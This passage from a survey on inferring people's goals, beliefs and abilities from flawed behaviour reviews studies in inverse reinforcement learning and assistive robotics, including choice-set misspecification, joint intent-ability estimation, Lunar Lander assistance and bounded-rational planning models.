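Then ten Virginia Tech students used a two-axis joystick to teach a real seven-jointed robot arm three tasks: dropping rubbish in a bin behind an obstacle, stacking a marker precisely, and carrying coffee upright. The researchers made each task impossible to demonstrate properly. In the rubbish task, students could control the position of the arm's hand but not rotate it around the obstacle. In the stacking task, random noise disturbed the arm. In the coffee task, moving the cup across the table also tilted it. Each student gave three to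 five demonstrations per task.

The robot that assumed full ability learned to reproduce the flawed demonstrations. The one that used all three kinds of alternative came closer to the intended reward and behaved better than both this robot and the one that used only noisy alternatives. The students also rated it higher than the other two, with differences significant at the 1% level.

Ten people is a small sample, and the equipment imposed roughly the same limits on all of them. The people the method is meant for differ widely in what they can do, so the study doesn't show how well one way of generating alternatives would fit them all. The method also has settings that need tuning and may depend on the environment.

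### Which errors reverse the inferred preference

Only some mistakes about the choice set do harm. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice a cheap bag with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both bags will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices.

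They sort such errors by whether the best option overall was available to the person and by how the robot's assumed set differs from the real one. To compare the classes, they ran simulations in four grids with patches of lava, where a simulated person demonstrated the best path in their choice set. Each class had 24 cases with randomly drawn choice sets. *Regret* here is the true reward the robot loses by using the wrong choice set for inference instead of the right one, so a negative value means the error helped.

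| Class | Was the best option open to the person? | Robot's assumed choice set | Mean regret | Usual effect on confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | Too small | 0.04 | Too high |
| A2 | Yes | Too large | −0.04 | Too low |
| A3 | Yes | Some options missing, others added | −0.001 | Too high |
| B2 | No | Too large | 0.228 | Too low |
| B3 | No | Some options missing, others added | 2.059 | No clear tendency |

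The median regret was zero in every class because the error often didn't change what the robot did next. The high average in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret, and one case with a regret of 24.7 accounts for about half of it.

When the person can choose the best option, and either the person's set of options or the set the robot assumes they have contains the other, the errors cancel out on average. Freedman and colleagues prove this for any situation in which the person would choose the same option from either set. Swapping the two sets then reverses the sign of the regret, so if both arrangements are equally likely, the expected regret is exactly zero, though individual cases can still go badly.

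The disasters happen when the person's choice is the worst option in the set the robot assumes they had, judged by what the person really wants. For this to happen, the robot must both add better options that the person didn't have and leave out every worse option that they did have. In the paper's example, a person has to choose between two long paths through lava and picks the one with slightly less lava. The robot compares it only with shorter paths that cross less lava, and infers that the person likes both lava and long walks. The same thing happens in the last row of the table about coffee. The robot's set includes all the smaller spills but not tipping out the whole cup, and its probability for the true goal falls from 12% to 5%.

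A realistic bias in which paths a person considers can mislead a robot, even when the sets of paths are not drawn at random. In a fifth grid, Freedman and colleagues simulated a person who considered only paths that end at the goal square, since "goal" usually means the end. The robot treated the goal as one feature among several and also considered a path that avoids the lava but never reaches the goal. That one extra path led the robot to badly misjudge the person's preferences, with a regret of 0.666.

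They therefore suggest erring towards a large choice set, the opposite of the advice in *I Know What You Meant*. The findings on confidence also conflict, because the robot in the simulations was overconfident when its choice set was too small. One reason is that the propositions in *I Know What You Meant* assume people are perfectly rational. If a robot instead allows for human error, adding an option can make it more or less confident, as the coffee table example shows.

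The practical disagreement is smaller than it looks. A large set of alternatives is safer partly because it is likely to include things worse than what the person did, and most of the generated alternatives in *I Know What You Meant* are also worse. In the coffee example, these worse options help, and the harm comes from better options that the user never had. The contents of the set therefore probably matter more than its size, and a designer should include many clumsier versions of the behaviour but few more skilful ones.

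The reassuring rows of the table also call for caution, because they apply when the best option is open to the person, and it usually isn't for someone who needs help with a task. Freedman and colleagues add that randomly drawn choice sets are not a realistic model of people.

### Inferring intent and ability together

In a choice set, an action is either something the person can do or something they can't. Lee, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *Getting to Know One Another*, instead define ability as the probability that an action succeeds, as the puzzle box calculations did. Their robot estimates this probability and the person's goal at the same time.

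The transition function has two factors. The first is the chance that an attempted action succeeds, which depends on the person. The second is what happens to the world after a success or a failure, which depends on physics and is the same for everyone. The robot counts successes and failures for each action and uses the share of successes as its estimate of the person's ability. If it started with imaginary counts of nine successes and one failure at the puzzle box, it would estimate the woman's chance of success at 90%. Seven failed tries would lower that to 9 in 17, or 53%.

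In simulation, the robot and a person filled a shopping list that only the person knew. The robot at first assumed that the person was fully capable, but it learned the person's real abilities within a few rounds. It also identified the list more accurately and earned more reward than a robot that inferred only the goal.

Lee and colleagues then recruited 28 people to do a similar task with a real Fetch robot. The rules barred the person from picking up the bottles of corrosive cleaner and the robot from picking up the sweets. Half of the yellow cups were faulty, with marks visible only under ultraviolet light. The person had a 50% chance of picking a good one, and the robot had an 80% chance. Each partner had six turns to fill a list of eight or nine items, so neither could fill it alone. Half of the participants worked with the new robot for five rounds, and the other half worked for five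 rounds with a robot that inferred only the goal.

After four people were excluded for failing a consistency check, teams with the new robot earned significantly more in the last three rounds (t(22) = 3.47, p = 0.002). Of the individual rounds, only the fourth showed a significant difference. Participants with the new robot also trusted it more (p = 0.037), but the two groups didn't differ significantly in their answers about whether the robot understood their abilities and intentions.

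The result supports joint inference but doesn't isolate its effect. Unlike the comparison robot, the new robot also had an incentive to teach people about its own limits, for instance by hovering over the sweets it couldn't pick up. More importantly for the woman with the box, participants could use a turn to signal that they wanted an item but couldn't pick it up, which leaves the robot much less to infer.

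Recent work estimates ability in more detail but mostly takes the goal as given. In *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026) consider a person who leaves a bulky object for a household robot to carry. The person may be dividing the work deliberately or may be unable to lift the object. Their robot samples many possible lists of abilities, plans the shared task under each list, and keeps the lists whose plans resemble what happened. In a simulated flat with 20 separate abilities, it made almost no errors after five tasks. A robot that assumed full ability never improved, and one that assumed only the abilities it had seen its partner use improved more slowly.

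The method was less accurate with real people. Fifteen participants played 15 rounds each of a cooperative cooking game, with some of ten abilities disabled. The method got between 46% and 75% of the abilities wrong, depending on which ones were missing, while random guessing would get about half wrong. People had sensible ways of playing that didn't match the single plan the robot had computed. Comparing each list with up to 50 different plans reduced the errors to between 27% and 39%, even though the robot knew exactly what the person was trying to cook. Tisnikar and colleagues leave estimating abilities and preferences together to future work.

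*Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses another source of evidence, the behaviour of whoever is already helping. In its simulations, two robots carry an object together, and one has a hidden fault, such as a joint that can't turn past a certain angle. If the faulty robot never takes an action, that action may be impossible for it or merely unnecessary. But its partner has to compensate for the fault, so the partner's movements also give evidence of it. When two fixed arms carried a beam, using both robots' actions roughly halved the error in identifying the fault.

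A new helper then took the partner's place on a different task with obstacles. In the hardest setting, with arms on moving bases, it succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 70% for a helper that was told the fault and 26% for one that did not account for it. A helper that imitated the demonstrations never succeeded at any new task. Ye and colleagues assume a known goal and robots that follow a known model of behaviour, and they tested no people. The idea should still carry over to people. If the woman's husband always holds two of the panels down for her, that is good evidence about what her hands can do.

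### A person who quits at once

These methods work best when there is plenty of behaviour to examine, but the woman with the puzzle box may only pick it up, look at it and put it down. None of the studies tested a case like this, so what follows is an inference from the propositions in *I Know What You Meant*.

Almost no behaviour similar to hers, or simpler, would distinguish one goal from another. She could put the box down slightly to the left, which is a noisy version of putting it down, or save effort by not picking it up. None of these actions opens the lid, so they are all about equally good for her whether or not she wants the contents. The choice set effectively contains one option, and the robot's belief stays at its prior.

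The cautious robot avoids a false conclusion about her goal, but it also learns nothing about that goal. With the earlier numbers, it stays at 50% and opens the box. This is an improvement, since under the fully capable model, the robot left the box closed. But the cautious robot opens it only because it started at 50%. If it had started at 5%, opening the box would be worth −0.5, and it would leave her alone even if she badly wanted what was inside.

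The same can happen even if she struggles with the lid for ten minutes. The coffee user's partial success is visible because some coffee stays in the cup, but a puzzle box is either open or closed. If the reward function scores only what happened, a failed try loses her a point under either goal and gains her nothing, so the robot learns no more about what she wants from a long failed struggle than from a short one. The earlier calculation treated her tries as evidence that she wanted the box open because it credited each try with its chance of success. Freedman and colleagues use a version of the formula that averages over the possible outcomes of a choice, which would restore this credit if the robot has some estimate of her chances.

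The robot built by Lee and colleagues makes such estimates by counting attempts, so someone who puts the box down without trying gives it nothing to count. If the robot starts by assuming that she is fully capable, as it did in simulation, it will still assume so after she quits, and will infer from her quitting that she didn't want the contents.

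## What the person believes they can do

The woman who puts the puzzle box down without trying it is acting on an estimate of her chances of success. This estimate, her *believed ability*, may be wrong. The earlier calculations assumed that she knew her chances, so they used a single number for both her believed ability and her actual chance of success.

We can separate them by considering four women who all want the contents. As before, the contents are worth 10, each try subtracts 1, quitting is worth 0 and β = 1.

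| | She thinks a try always works | She thinks a try works 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| A try always works | Tries, and opens the box | Walks away 62% of the time from a box she could open |
| A try works 5% of the time | Tries again and again, and usually fails | Walks away 62% of the time, with good reason |

The chance of quitting is the same within each column because a woman decides whether to try based on what she expects to happen, and her true ability matters only once she tries.

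The likelihood should therefore use the chance of success that the discouraged woman believes she has. Suppose an observer has measured her ability perfectly, perhaps by counting her successes on similar boxes, and uses her true 100% chance of success in the formula. After she quits once, the observer will calculate a 0.02% probability that she wants the contents, when the correct figure is 46%. An observer that wrongly thought she had a 5% chance would get 46%, because 5% is the chance she believes she has.

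She is also hard to tell apart from a woman who does not want the contents. That woman quits 73% of the time, whatever she believes about the lid.

The overconfident woman leads an observer to the opposite error. If her belief never changes, she needs 20 tries on average, so she spends 20 points of effort on something worth 10. An observer that knows her real chance is 5%, and assumes she knows it too, can explain her persistence only by supposing that the contents are worth 200 to her, because 0.05 × 200 = 10.

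A helper still needs to know her true ability to choose the right help. After the discouraged woman quits, opening the box for her is worth 3.6 on average, while telling her that one try will open it is worth 4.0 if she believes it. A woman who wants the contents then opens the box herself, and one who doesn't will usually still walk away. But the advice has to be true, because a woman whose real chance is 5% would act on it and make tries worth −0.5 each.

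### False beliefs in the likelihood

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman put the person's beliefs directly into the likelihood. In their model, a person assigns probabilities to the states the world might be in, revises them by Bayes' rule after each observation, and then chooses according to

P(a | b, R) ∝ exp(β × EU(a; b, R))

Here b is the set of beliefs, and EU is the total reward the person expects from action a, averaged over the states they think possible. The true state affects what the person sees and what happens to them, but it doesn't enter the choice itself. The observer knows neither b nor R, and infers them together:

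P(R, b | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R, b) × P(R) × P(b)

The full model treats the amount of noise as unknown too, along with whether the person discounts the future hyperbolically and whether they foresee giving in to temptation.

In one worked case, someone walks through a small neighbourhood to find a meal. The short route to a vegetarian café goes past a doughnut shop, but the walker takes a longer route past a closed noodle shop and ends up at the café. They may have been avoiding the doughnuts or walking erratically. They may also have wanted noodles, not known the shop was closed, and settled for the café.

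The model's conclusions about belief and desire depend on each other. If the walker was confident the noodle shop was open, the route makes most sense if they like noodles a lot. If they didn't think it was open, the route is equally probable however much they like noodles. The same holds for a woman who is certain the box is glued shut. A try is worth −1 to her whatever the box contains, so the model can't infer what she wants from her walking away.

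To see whether people reason similarly, the researchers showed 40 people this walk and asked them to explain it in writing. Another 31 explained a walk in which someone passes one doughnut shop and eats at another further on. Nobody told either group what the walker knew. For each walk, the three kinds of explanation people gave most often also scored highest in the model, and explanations based on false beliefs or simple preferences ranked above those based on temptation.

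In a separate experiment, 120 people learned that the walker was fully informed and saw earlier trips that suggested a liking for the café. They rated temptation as the most plausible explanation. Observers can evidently explain the same behaviour differently depending on what they know about the person's knowledge, though the earlier trips may account for some of the difference.

The paper's closest numerical match between the model and people is about temptation and has no bearing on false beliefs. After seeing a walker choose doughnuts twice and the café once, 54% of 50 people judged that the walker preferred the café, and the model gave this a probability of 59%. The margin of error on the 54% was seven points, so people may be evenly split. More fundamentally, the researchers invented the walkers, so there were no real preferences to check the answers against. The experiments show that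 the model's inferences somewhat resemble people's, and Evans and his co-authors list finding a better standard than human judgement as a priority.

### Learning how a person expects the world to respond

When someone walks a few steps through a neighbourhood, several combinations of beliefs and desires can often explain their path. An observer can rule some out by first watching the person pursue a goal the observer already knows.

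Suppose the woman is given a series of identical boxes, each containing a prize she values at 10, and she tries 38% of them. By the Boltzmann formula, 10p − 1 = ln(0.38/0.62) ≈ −0.5, where p is the chance of success she believes she has, so p is about 5%. She later tries 62% of a second series, whose contents the observer doesn't know. Now 0.05V − 1 ≈ 0.5, so V, the value of the contents to her, is about 30. An observer that assumed she expected every try to succeed would estimate V at about 1.5.

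*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) applies this idea to all of a person's beliefs about how actions change the world, which the paper calls the *internal dynamics*. The method has four steps.

1. The person performs several tasks whose reward functions the researchers know. The record shows each situation and the action taken. It can't show what the person expected the action to do.
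2. The algorithm starts with a guess, T̂, at the person's internal dynamics. For each task i, the value of an action to someone who believes T̂ is Q(s, a) = E[Rᵢ(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]. The average is over the next states s′ that T̂ predicts, V(s′) is the value of being in s′ for someone who goes on choosing by the Boltzmann formula, and γ sets the weight of later rewards.
3. The algorithm adjusts T̂ until the recorded actions are as probable as possible under the Boltzmann formula. In practice it adjusts the values and T̂ together, and penalises any mismatch between them.
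4. On a new task with an unknown goal, T̂ replaces the true transition function in the likelihood.

With only one known task, the third step has a useless solution, in which the person believes that every action leads straight to the goal. Someone who believed that might do anything, so the belief explains any behaviour. Using several tasks with different goals rules this solution out, because a single T̂ has to account for the person's behaviour in all of them. The researchers also tried limiting T̂ to outcomes that some real action could have produced.

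The first tests of the method used simulated people. In one, the controls for moving around a grid of 49 squares were scrambled, so that pressing left might move the person down. The simulated person made nearly the best choices given its wrong beliefs about what each button did. With 1,000 demonstrations of each training task, the method recovered those beliefs more accurately as the number of tasks grew. It did much better when the scrambling was the same everywhere than when it varied across the grid. In a second simulation, the arrow keys set an object's acceleration, but the person thought that they set its velocity and that inertia didn't exist. The method recovered both mistaken beliefs.

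The test most relevant to inferring goals used the grid again. A standard IRL algorithm that assumed the demonstrator's beliefs were correct failed to learn the reward from these misguided demonstrations. The same algorithm learned the reward accurately when it used the fitted beliefs. A method that estimated beliefs and reward at the same time did better than chance, but much worse than learning the beliefs first.

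### Twelve people land a spacecraft

Reddy and colleagues then recruited 12 people to play Lunar Lander, the spacecraft game that Hong and colleagues later used. The landing site could be in any of nine places, which gave the researchers nine tasks with known goals. Each person played 45 rounds alone and 45 with assistance, in varying order.

Unassisted players crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. The internal dynamics that best explained their flying had a slower game speed than the real one, which makes forces weaker and motion less abrupt. The assistant used this model to estimate where a player expected a button to take the craft, then chose the real action that would take it there, without needing information about which site the player was aiming for.

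With this help, players landed successfully far more often (F(1,11) = 109.58, p < 0.0001) and crashed far less often (F(1,11) = 126.33, p < 0.0001). They also went from 18 actions a minute to 84. Even without help, they rated their understanding of how to complete the task at 6.42 on a seven-point scale. But they rated the statement that their intended actions were carried out at only 2.75 without the assistant, compared with 5.25 with it. The players knew what they wanted to do but misjudged how to do it, which is the assumption behind the method.

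The study is weaker evidence about beliefs than about assistance. Assisted craft moved 30% more slowly on average, which might help even a player who understood gravity but was slow at the controls. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge a related possibility, that people who know the real dynamics plan with a simplified version because the real one is too hard to think through. The assistant also inferred only where the player wanted to be a moment later. The study did not use the human flights to infer a reward function on a new task, so only the simulations support that part of the argument.

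### When no goal is known in advance

The method depends on having tasks with known goals. In the reviews that the machine learning conference NIPS published alongside Reddy and colleagues' *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018), one reviewer points out that a reward is easy to specify for a video game and asks how anyone would get a person to pursue a given reward in a real application. Reddy and colleagues report that their algorithm can in principle work without known rewards, but that the correct beliefs are then usually too difficult to learn.

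In some settings, the goal is known. A teacher sets the exercise, for example. Reddy and colleagues cite earlier work in which Anna Rafferty and others inferred students' misconceptions from their moves in educational games and used those misconceptions to choose hints. Someone practising with a new wheelchair or robot arm can agree to steer it to a marked spot. Known goals are much harder to find when the observer meets a stranger in the middle of a task.

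Even when an experimenter sets the task, the person has the intended goal only if they care about it. Suppose the observer assumes the prize is worth 10 to the woman, but it is worth only 5 to her, and she thinks she has a 20% chance of success. The observer will infer that she thinks her chance is 10%, because 0.1 × 10 = 0.2 × 5, and will then overestimate by a factor of two how much she values whatever she tries for later.

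The belief also has to carry over from the known task to the unknown one. A mistaken idea about gravity affects every landing, but the woman who thinks this particular box is glued shut may be confident that she can open others. An observer who watched her open practice boxes would then overestimate her confidence about this one.

Another reviewer objected that people who badly misunderstand how the world works will usually adapt what they want to fit their mistaken beliefs. The woman may have stopped wanting the contents because she decided long ago that she couldn't have them. The method would correctly infer that she doesn't want them now, but that may not settle whether she would be glad of help.

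### Beliefs that change while the observer watches

Reddy and colleagues assume that the person's beliefs stay fixed, which they consider reasonable for someone who has practised with a machine and still finds it unintuitive. But beginners constantly revise their beliefs, and allowing for this can change what the observer should conclude.

Suppose the woman tries to open the box twice, fails both times and quits. The observer knows that her real chance of success is 5%, but thinks she was equally likely to start out believing it was 5% or 100%. If her belief can't change, the observer gives a 46% probability that she wants the contents. A confident woman who wanted them would almost never have quit, so the observer can nearly rule out that case. If one failure would lower a confident woman's belief to 5%, the probability is 75%, because a confident woman who wanted the contents would almost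 certainly have made the first try and might then have quit soon after.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues mathematically model an observer watching two kinds of learner. The first is the no-regret learner, whose average shortfall from the best policy shrinks to zero. The second is a *Boltzmann learner*, who chooses by the Boltzmann formula using a current estimate of what each action is worth. This estimate may be poor at first, but its total error over T steps must grow more slowly than T, so its average error shrinks to zero. In both cases the learner sees the reward for each action, while the observer sees only the actions.

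| What the observer tries to recover | No-regret learner | Boltzmann learner |
|---|---|---|
| The best action | Guaranteed | Conjectured |
| The choice probabilities that the true rewards imply | No guarantee possible | Conjectured |
| The value of every action | No guarantee possible | Guaranteed, once the person has tried every action |

The negative results have a short proof. Someone who always takes the same action has no regret if that action is much better than the rest or if all the actions are equally good. Their behaviour is identical in both cases, so any estimate must be badly wrong in at least one.

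For the Boltzmann learner, the observer counts how often the person takes each action and solves the formula for the difference in value between actions. With two options, the estimated difference in value between trying and quitting is (1/β) × ln(tries/quits). If the person's total error grows like √T, the observer's grows roughly like √(T log T), so its average error also shrinks towards zero. This works because a Boltzmann learner occasionally takes even the actions they think are poor, which gives the observer some information about how poor they think those actions are.

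The guarantee starts only once the person has tried every action at least once. Until the woman first tries a box, the formula takes the logarithm of zero, which gives a try a value of minus infinity. If she thinks her chance is 5%, she tries 38% of boxes at β = 1 but only about 0.7% at β = 10. A person who acts more firmly on her beliefs takes longer to discover that they are wrong, which also delays the observer. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee may lose its usefulness for this reason when there are many possible actions.

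Neither version of the model covers someone who gives up early and never returns, because the theorems assume that learning eventually succeeds. If the discouraged woman could open every box, she loses 9 points on each one she leaves, so her average regret never shrinks. Her estimate that a try is worth −0.5 also never approaches the true value of 9.

### People who are still discovering what they like

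The woman might also be unsure whether she would enjoy what is in the box. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies people in this position. A *multi-armed bandit* is a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. Each pull of an arm earns a reward and teaches the player something about that arm. In the paper's version, the person asks for an arm and a robot decides which one to pull. The person sees the payout, but the robot sees only the requests.

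Abdel Sadek and colleagues allow situations that change from step to step, assume less about how the person learns, and ask whether an observer who can't intervene will recover the rewards. Chan and colleagues consider only the bandit, and their robot's task is to help the person earn more, even if it never learns how much each arm is worth. The robot can also expose the person to arms they would never have tried, which makes a large difference to someone who gives up early.

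Chan and colleagues consider a person who has one option of known value and another they are still learning about, and who always asks for whichever has done better so far. The robot chooses the option the person has requested most often, which would be sensible if the person already knew what they liked. Chan and colleagues prove that the person and the robot can settle on the known option for ever, even when the other is better.

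For example, leaving a puzzle box is worth a known 0. Suppose a try succeeds half the time, so it is worth 4 on average, but the woman judges it only by her own experience so far. If her first try fails, her average is −1, so she never tries again. Half of the women like her will give up after one try, and a robot that copies their most frequent choice will leave the boxes alone too. More observation makes this worse, because the robot counts every further quit in favor of quitting.

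The robot can solve this problem by doing some of the exploring. It can keep trying every arm, less and less often but without ever stopping, and otherwise pull the arm the person has requested most. If the person most often requests the arm with the best average so far, the robot will eventually choose the best arm almost always. In a variant where the robot had to choose between acting and letting the person act, training produced a similar strategy. The robot first sampled the arms for the person, then watched what the person chose, and then acted on those choices.

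Chan and colleagues tested several learning strategies in simulations with four arms and 50 rounds, where each pull gave a reward of 1 or 0. When the simulated person usually chose the arm with the best record and occasionally chose at random, a robot that correctly modeled how the person learned raised their total reward by 2.13. A robot that assumed the person already knew how good each arm was and made random mistakes lowered it by 3.95. For all but one of the learning strategies, help based on that assumption was worse than no help.

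Someone who gives up on an option after a single failure can still be easy to help. One simulated strategy stayed with an arm after a payout and switched after every failure. This strategy performs poorly alone, but the robot can infer from each request whether the last pull paid out. With a robot that correctly modeled the strategy, it lost 3.5 points compared with always pulling the best arm, close to the 3.2 lost by the best unassisted learner in the study. With a robot that treated the switches as random mistakes, it did worse than it would have alone. The simulated people were simple programs, and Chan and colleagues leave tests with real people to future work.

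The bandit doesn't model differences in ability. An arm gives the same reward whoever pulls it, so the robot can teach a person about an arm by pulling it for them. If the discouraged woman doesn't know whether she would like the contents, a helper can open one box and show her. But if she doubts her own ability, she learns little about what she could do by watching a robot open it. To correct that belief, the helper has to get her to try for herself and to keep trying after an unlucky first attempt.

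## What the person can work out

Someone holding a scrambled Rubik's cube can turn every face and knows exactly what each turn does. Most people still can't solve it, because they can't find a sequence of turns that leads to the solved cube.

The puzzle box can pose the same difficulty. Suppose it has four panels and opens after fourteen moves in the right order. Each of the first six moves visibly frees the next panel, so the woman finds them easily. The last eight show no progress until the lid opens, which leaves 4⁸ = 65,536 possible sequences. At ten seconds each, trying half of them would take about 91 hours. If somebody told her the next four moves, only 256 sequences would remain, and she could try them all in under 45 minutes.

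### Knowing the rules without knowing what follows

Her fingers can produce all 65,536 sequences, including the one that opens the box. A designer could remove exactly that sequence from her choice set so that the observer stops comparing her quitting with opening the box. But the designer would have to put it back after a hint, even though the hint doesn't change what her hands can do.

A false belief about the mechanism doesn't explain her quitting either, because she can correctly predict what any single move will do. She may correctly believe that she has a 5% chance of opening the box, and that belief would predict her quitting well enough. But it wouldn't explain why her chance is 5%, or why four moves of advice should raise it to nearly 100%.

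The models so far assume *logical omniscience*, which means knowing every consequence of what one knows. A logically omniscient person who knows the rules of the cube and sees its colours already knows which sequences of moves solve it. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman let a person be wrong about whether a noodle shop is open, but their model still gives that person the expected value of every action without the person having to work it out.

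Even a machine with correct knowledge of the rules can fail to find actions that reach a goal. *IMWM* (2026) studies planners that generate a limited number of action sequences, predict where each one leads, and choose among them. The researchers replaced the predictions with the real environment to rule out prediction errors, but the planner still failed. In 86 of 87 failures on one simulated task and 127 of 139 on another, none of the sequences it generated at either planning point would have reached the goal.

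A failed search may also prove very little. The search procedure in *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026) returns one result when it has tried every possibility, which proves that no plan exists, and a different result when it reaches its search limit first, since a plan may still exist. The woman who puts the box down has stopped before trying everything, so she may not know whether it can be opened.

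### Why random error doesn't fit

Suppose she makes the first six moves correctly and then puts the box down, eight moves from opening the lid. The contents are worth 10 to her, each move subtracts 0.1, and a wrong move takes one more move to undo. In the Boltzmann formula, the correct next move is then worth 10 − 0.8 = 9.2, a wrong one 9.0 and quitting 0.

| β | Six correct moves in a row, if she wants the contents | Quitting at that point, if she wants the contents | Probability that she wants them, given both (from even odds) |
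|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 50% | about 1 in 10⁶⁴ | effectively zero |
| 0.09 | about 1 in 7,000 | 10% | 52% |

At β = 16, the formula explains her good start but not why she stopped. The observer concludes that she has no interest in the contents and made six correct moves by accident, even though the chance of that is about 1 in 500,000. At β = 0.09, quitting is less surprising, but the formula predicts wrong moves throughout the attempt, so the observer learns almost nothing from watching her.

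No intermediate value of β solves this, because a wrong seventh move loses no more reward than a wrong sixth. The only difference is that the seventh move is harder to find, which the formula doesn't account for.

*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* illustrates the problem with an agent in a maze. The agent goes to a blue star when that is the only one available, and to an orange star when it can choose between them. When the route to the orange star is made harder to find but not longer, the agent goes to the blue one. No reward function makes all three choices optimal. Random error can't explain the switch to blue either, because the value of each star hasn't changed.

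### Planning a few steps, then acting

A *search budget* is the amount of planning a person does before acting or stopping. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models a person who plans within such a budget and then acts on whatever plan they have.

1. The person draws a budget at random, counted in situations they will consider. After each one they continue with probability q, and the search ends once they have failed to continue r times. With q = 0.95 and r = 2, the average budget is 38 situations.
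2. They search forward from where they are. The model gives each situation a score f, which adds the cost of getting there to a rough guess at the remaining distance, and picks the next situation to explore with probability proportional to exp(−f/γ). A larger γ makes the search more haphazard.
3. When they find the goal or the budget runs out, they adopt the route to the last situation they picked, even if it stops short of the goal.
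4. They follow that route, and plan again when it ends or something unexpected happens.

The observer infers the person's goal from their actions. It keeps a set of hypotheses, each with a goal and a partial plan, and gives more weight to those that match what the person does. It extends a plan only when the person has acted beyond its end. Unlike a Boltzmann observer, this search-based observer doesn't have to work out perfect play for every possible goal in advance, so in principle it could recognise that someone is trying to solve a cube without being able to solve the cube itself.

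One of the test environments is a maze with three coloured gems, some behind locked doors, and keys that each open one door. In one example, the blue gem is behind two doors. The agent picks up a key, walks past the door to the red gem, ignores two more keys and opens the first door on the way to the blue gem. It now has no key for the second door and can never get one.

The search-based observer rules out the red gem when the agent passes the red gem's door, and settles on the blue gem when the agent wastes its key. The agent's estimate of distance ignores doors, so an agent that wants the blue gem and plans only a little way ahead is quite likely to waste the key, while one that wants another gem has little reason to. A Boltzmann observer continues to favour the red gem. A third method, which scores plans by how much longer they are than the best one, returns to treating all three gems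 as equally likely, because it can't represent a plan that fails.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues then measured how often each observer ranked the true goal first. Each cell in the table gives the figure for a quarter of the behaviour, then for three quarters.

| Task | Search-based observer | Boltzmann observer | Boltzmann observer given the test routes in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a taxi passenger (3 goals) | 53%, 67% | 33%, 92% | 42%, 86% |
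| Doors, keys and gems (3 goals) | 74%, 74% | 33%, 33% | 44%, 80% |
| Spelling words with blocks (5 goals) | 78%, 91% | 42%, 56% | 73%, 96% |
| Detecting a computer intruder's aim (20 goals) | 65%, 87% | 5%, 5% | 94%, 100% |

The ordinary Boltzmann observer did badly outside the taxi task mostly because its calculations never converged. In the gem maze it averaged 154 seconds per step, compared with 0.86 for the search-based observer. The observer in the last column computed values for the situations that mattered, so it gives a fairer test of the two theories of behaviour. It was behind the search-based observer early on in three of the four tasks but ahead in all four by the end. The search-based observer is therefore clearly faster and better at early guesses, but its advantage in accuracy is less clear.

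The simulated non-optimal behaviour also came from the search model that the observer assumed. After three quarters of each route from five real people, the search-based observer ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the gem maze and 73% in the spelling task. In a separate pilot, eight people watched ten routes through the maze, six of them flawed or failed, and guessed the goal as they went. Their guesses correlated at 0.89 with the search-based observer's and at 0.51 with the better-informed Boltzmann observer's.

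### Telling a bad plan from a slip

*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) adds to the same model two kinds of error that don't come from too little planning. A person may briefly confuse the goal with a similar one, as when someone spelling "pear" with blocks stacks "paer". They may also do something they didn't intend, such as dropping a block.

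In the first of two experiments, the researchers analysed the judgements of 18 people who watched 16 routes through the gem maze. On one route, the agent uses up a key and can then no longer reach the red gem. People identified the red gem as the goal as soon as the agent opened the door, although they could see that the agent would never reach it. The Boltzmann observer shifted its estimate of the goal towards the yellow gem, the only one still within reach without keys, because it treated the agent's failure to get the red gem as evidence of a different goal.

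The full model's correlation with people's judgements was 0.87 over all 16 routes and 0.86 in the second experiment, which used the spelling task and the judgements of 27 people. After "paer", the Boltzmann observer favoured "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from there than "pear".

The Boltzmann observer did well in the spelling task when a bad plan took only one or two moves to correct, so treating short-sightedness as random error works tolerably well when the consequences are small and reversible. People were good at inferring the goals, and they seem not to need an explicit diagnosis of the mistakes to do so. When asked, they noticed 81% of the mistakes in the maze and 70% in the spelling task, but they correctly identified unintended actions only 20% of the time.

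People also save thought by relying on familiar routines. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of someone crossing a city who chooses between walking and taking a taxi, and never thinks of borrowing a friend's bicycle, which would be faster. Standard methods would infer that this person likes sitting in taxis. Cundy and Filan instead model people as choosing among whole routines as well as single actions. Their model predicted people's target pages in a Wikipedia navigation game considerably better than the standard method did. Such a person could plan quite far ahead and still miss the best plan because it isn't built from their usual routines.

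### Estimating the budget from behaviour

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues chose the average budget themselves. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* instead estimates it from what people do. The method requires a planning procedure that can be interrupted at any point and still give an answer. Running such a procedure once for 20 steps also produces the answers for every smaller budget, so the observer can compare all of them with about as much computation as the largest one requires.

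The researchers first generated artificial data from five agents with budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps in a maze with five exits. The observer had to infer the exits' values. The model predicted 44% of the agents' next moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model. It recovered the budgets almost perfectly, and the researchers attribute its remaining errors to the values it inferred for the exits. In this test, where the data fitted the model exactly, the agents' budgets were easier to infer than the exits' values.

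The second domain was a game in which one player describes a colour so that another can pick it out of three. Here the budget is how many rounds of "what will the listener think I mean?" reasoning a speaker does. Estimating it made almost no difference to accuracy. With players grouped by skill, the budget model identified the intended colour 84.0% of the time and a Boltzmann version 83.9%. With grouping by difficulty, the budget model scored 82.7% and the Boltzmann version 83.5%. The inferred budgets still made sense, since the weakest players appeared to do no such reasoning.

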